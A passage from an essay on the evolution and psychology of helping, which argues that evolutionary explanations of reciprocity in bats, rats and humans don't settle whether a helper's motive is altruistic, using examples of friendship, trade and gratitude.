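Earl and colleagues argue that biologists shouldn't treat kinship, shared advantages and reciprocity as competing explanations of helping. Reciprocity can't begin until some animals already help, and the first helpers presumably helped relatives or gained some immediate advantage. We should therefore expect reciprocity to be mixed with other causes. If so, finding one cause of a starling's help may not be enough to classify it as altruism or mutual benefit. We would have to add up all the effects on the helper's own reproduction.

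### Why help evolved and what the helper wants

Suppose researchers eventually show that vampire bats feed each other because ancestors that did so got blood in return. That would explain why bats tend to feed their partners, but we still wouldn't know what, if anything, a bat wants when she regurgitates blood. Okasha suggests that returned help can seem like mere "delayed self-interest", and he thinks Trivers was tempted by this view. But concluding that each bat is really looking after herself would repeat the mistake of calling kin selection selfish.

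Schweinfurth and Call describe several ways an animal might come to return favours. It could remember what each partner had given and calculate what it owed. It could form a simple attitude to a partner, such as "this one was nice to me last time", as rats appear to do. Or it could become attached to partners that treat it well, and help them because it likes them, as Schweinfurth and Call think vampire bats do. All of these can produce a fair balance of favours over time, but only an animal that calculates needs any idea of repayment.

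People can calculate when they return favours, but according to Schweinfurth and Call they rarely do, except in business. Trivers suggested in his original paper that we rely mostly on feelings. Sympathy moves us to help, gratitude reflects how much someone has helped us, guilt discourages us from cheating, and trust guides our choice of partners. If he was right, natural selection may have favoured sympathy because it tended to benefit the helper, but the sympathy could still be for the other person.

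A woman drives a friend of thirty years to hospital every week for treatment, and neither could say which of them has done more for the other. Perhaps people form such friendships because our ancestors with loyal friends were more likely to survive a bad winter, but the driver may never have thought of this evolutionary explanation. If she wants her friend to recover for her friend's own sake, she is an altruist on the standard account. She is one in Kraut's weak sense even if she also enjoys the company on the way.

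Friendships often end when one person does all the giving, but that doesn't show that the giver was trying to get something back. She may have stopped caring about someone who didn't seem to care about her. Similarly, if the missing bat experiment showed that bats stop feeding partners that fail to repay them, the bats would meet Carter and Wilkinson's definition of reciprocity, but we still couldn't infer that they had been hoping for repayment.

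Cases where a friend can't repay are more revealing. Someone who helps only as an investment has the same reason to stop helping a friend who is dying as one who is too selfish to repay her. Most people treat the two very differently, and many do more for a dying friend than they ever did before. This is a problem for any theory on which friendship is a series of loans. Tooby and Cosmides (1996), in *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, compare it to a banker's problem, which is that the people who most need money are the worst risks. They look for ways natural selection could have produced people who help their friends at such times without strict repayment.

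A trader does keep track of what he gives and what he expects in return. A farmer lends his neighbour a tractor in June because he will need the neighbour's harvester in August, and he wouldn't lend it otherwise. The neighbour benefits as much as he would from a gift, but the farmer wants that benefit only as a means to getting the harvester, so the loan isn't altruistic even in Kraut's weak sense. That doesn't make it wrong. If the harvester breaks down in July and the farmer gets nothing, he loses out, but the loan still isn't altruistic, because his reason for making it was the same. If he also wanted to help his neighbour, his motives were mixed, and we would judge the loan in the same way as the careful driver's caution.

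Both ways of counting fitness would put this farmer in the same category as the friend who drives to the hospital. If we count over a lifetime, lending and driving friends to hospital are both mutual benefit, as long as each habit brings enough in return. If we count only what each person gives up at the time, both are altruism. But most people would think it a serious mistake to group the two together.

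Gratitude falls between friendship and trade because a grateful person is responding to a past favour instead of seeking a future one. Suppose a man brought his neighbour meals while she was ill. A year later he is about to emigrate, and she spends her last free day helping him pack, though she doesn't expect to see him again. She isn't seeking a future favour, but she may still be helping only to be free of an obligation, like the man in Kraut's example who helps a woman only because she was once kind to him. We could find out by asking whether it matters to her that her help is useful. A person who only wants to be free of an obligation can meet it with an expensive present that has to go straight into storage. If she cares about her neighbour, she will want to know what he needs, and his earlier kindness may be how she came to care about him.

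Some people respond to kindness by helping a third person. A driver who got help from a stranger when her car broke down may stop for the next stranded car she sees. Schweinfurth and Call use the term *generalised reciprocity* for this, and experimenters have found it in female rats, which are more generous to a new partner after others have fed them. The stranded motorist has done nothing for the driver and probably never will. She may want to help him for his own sake, or she may only feel that it is her turn, which would be what Batson calls principlism.
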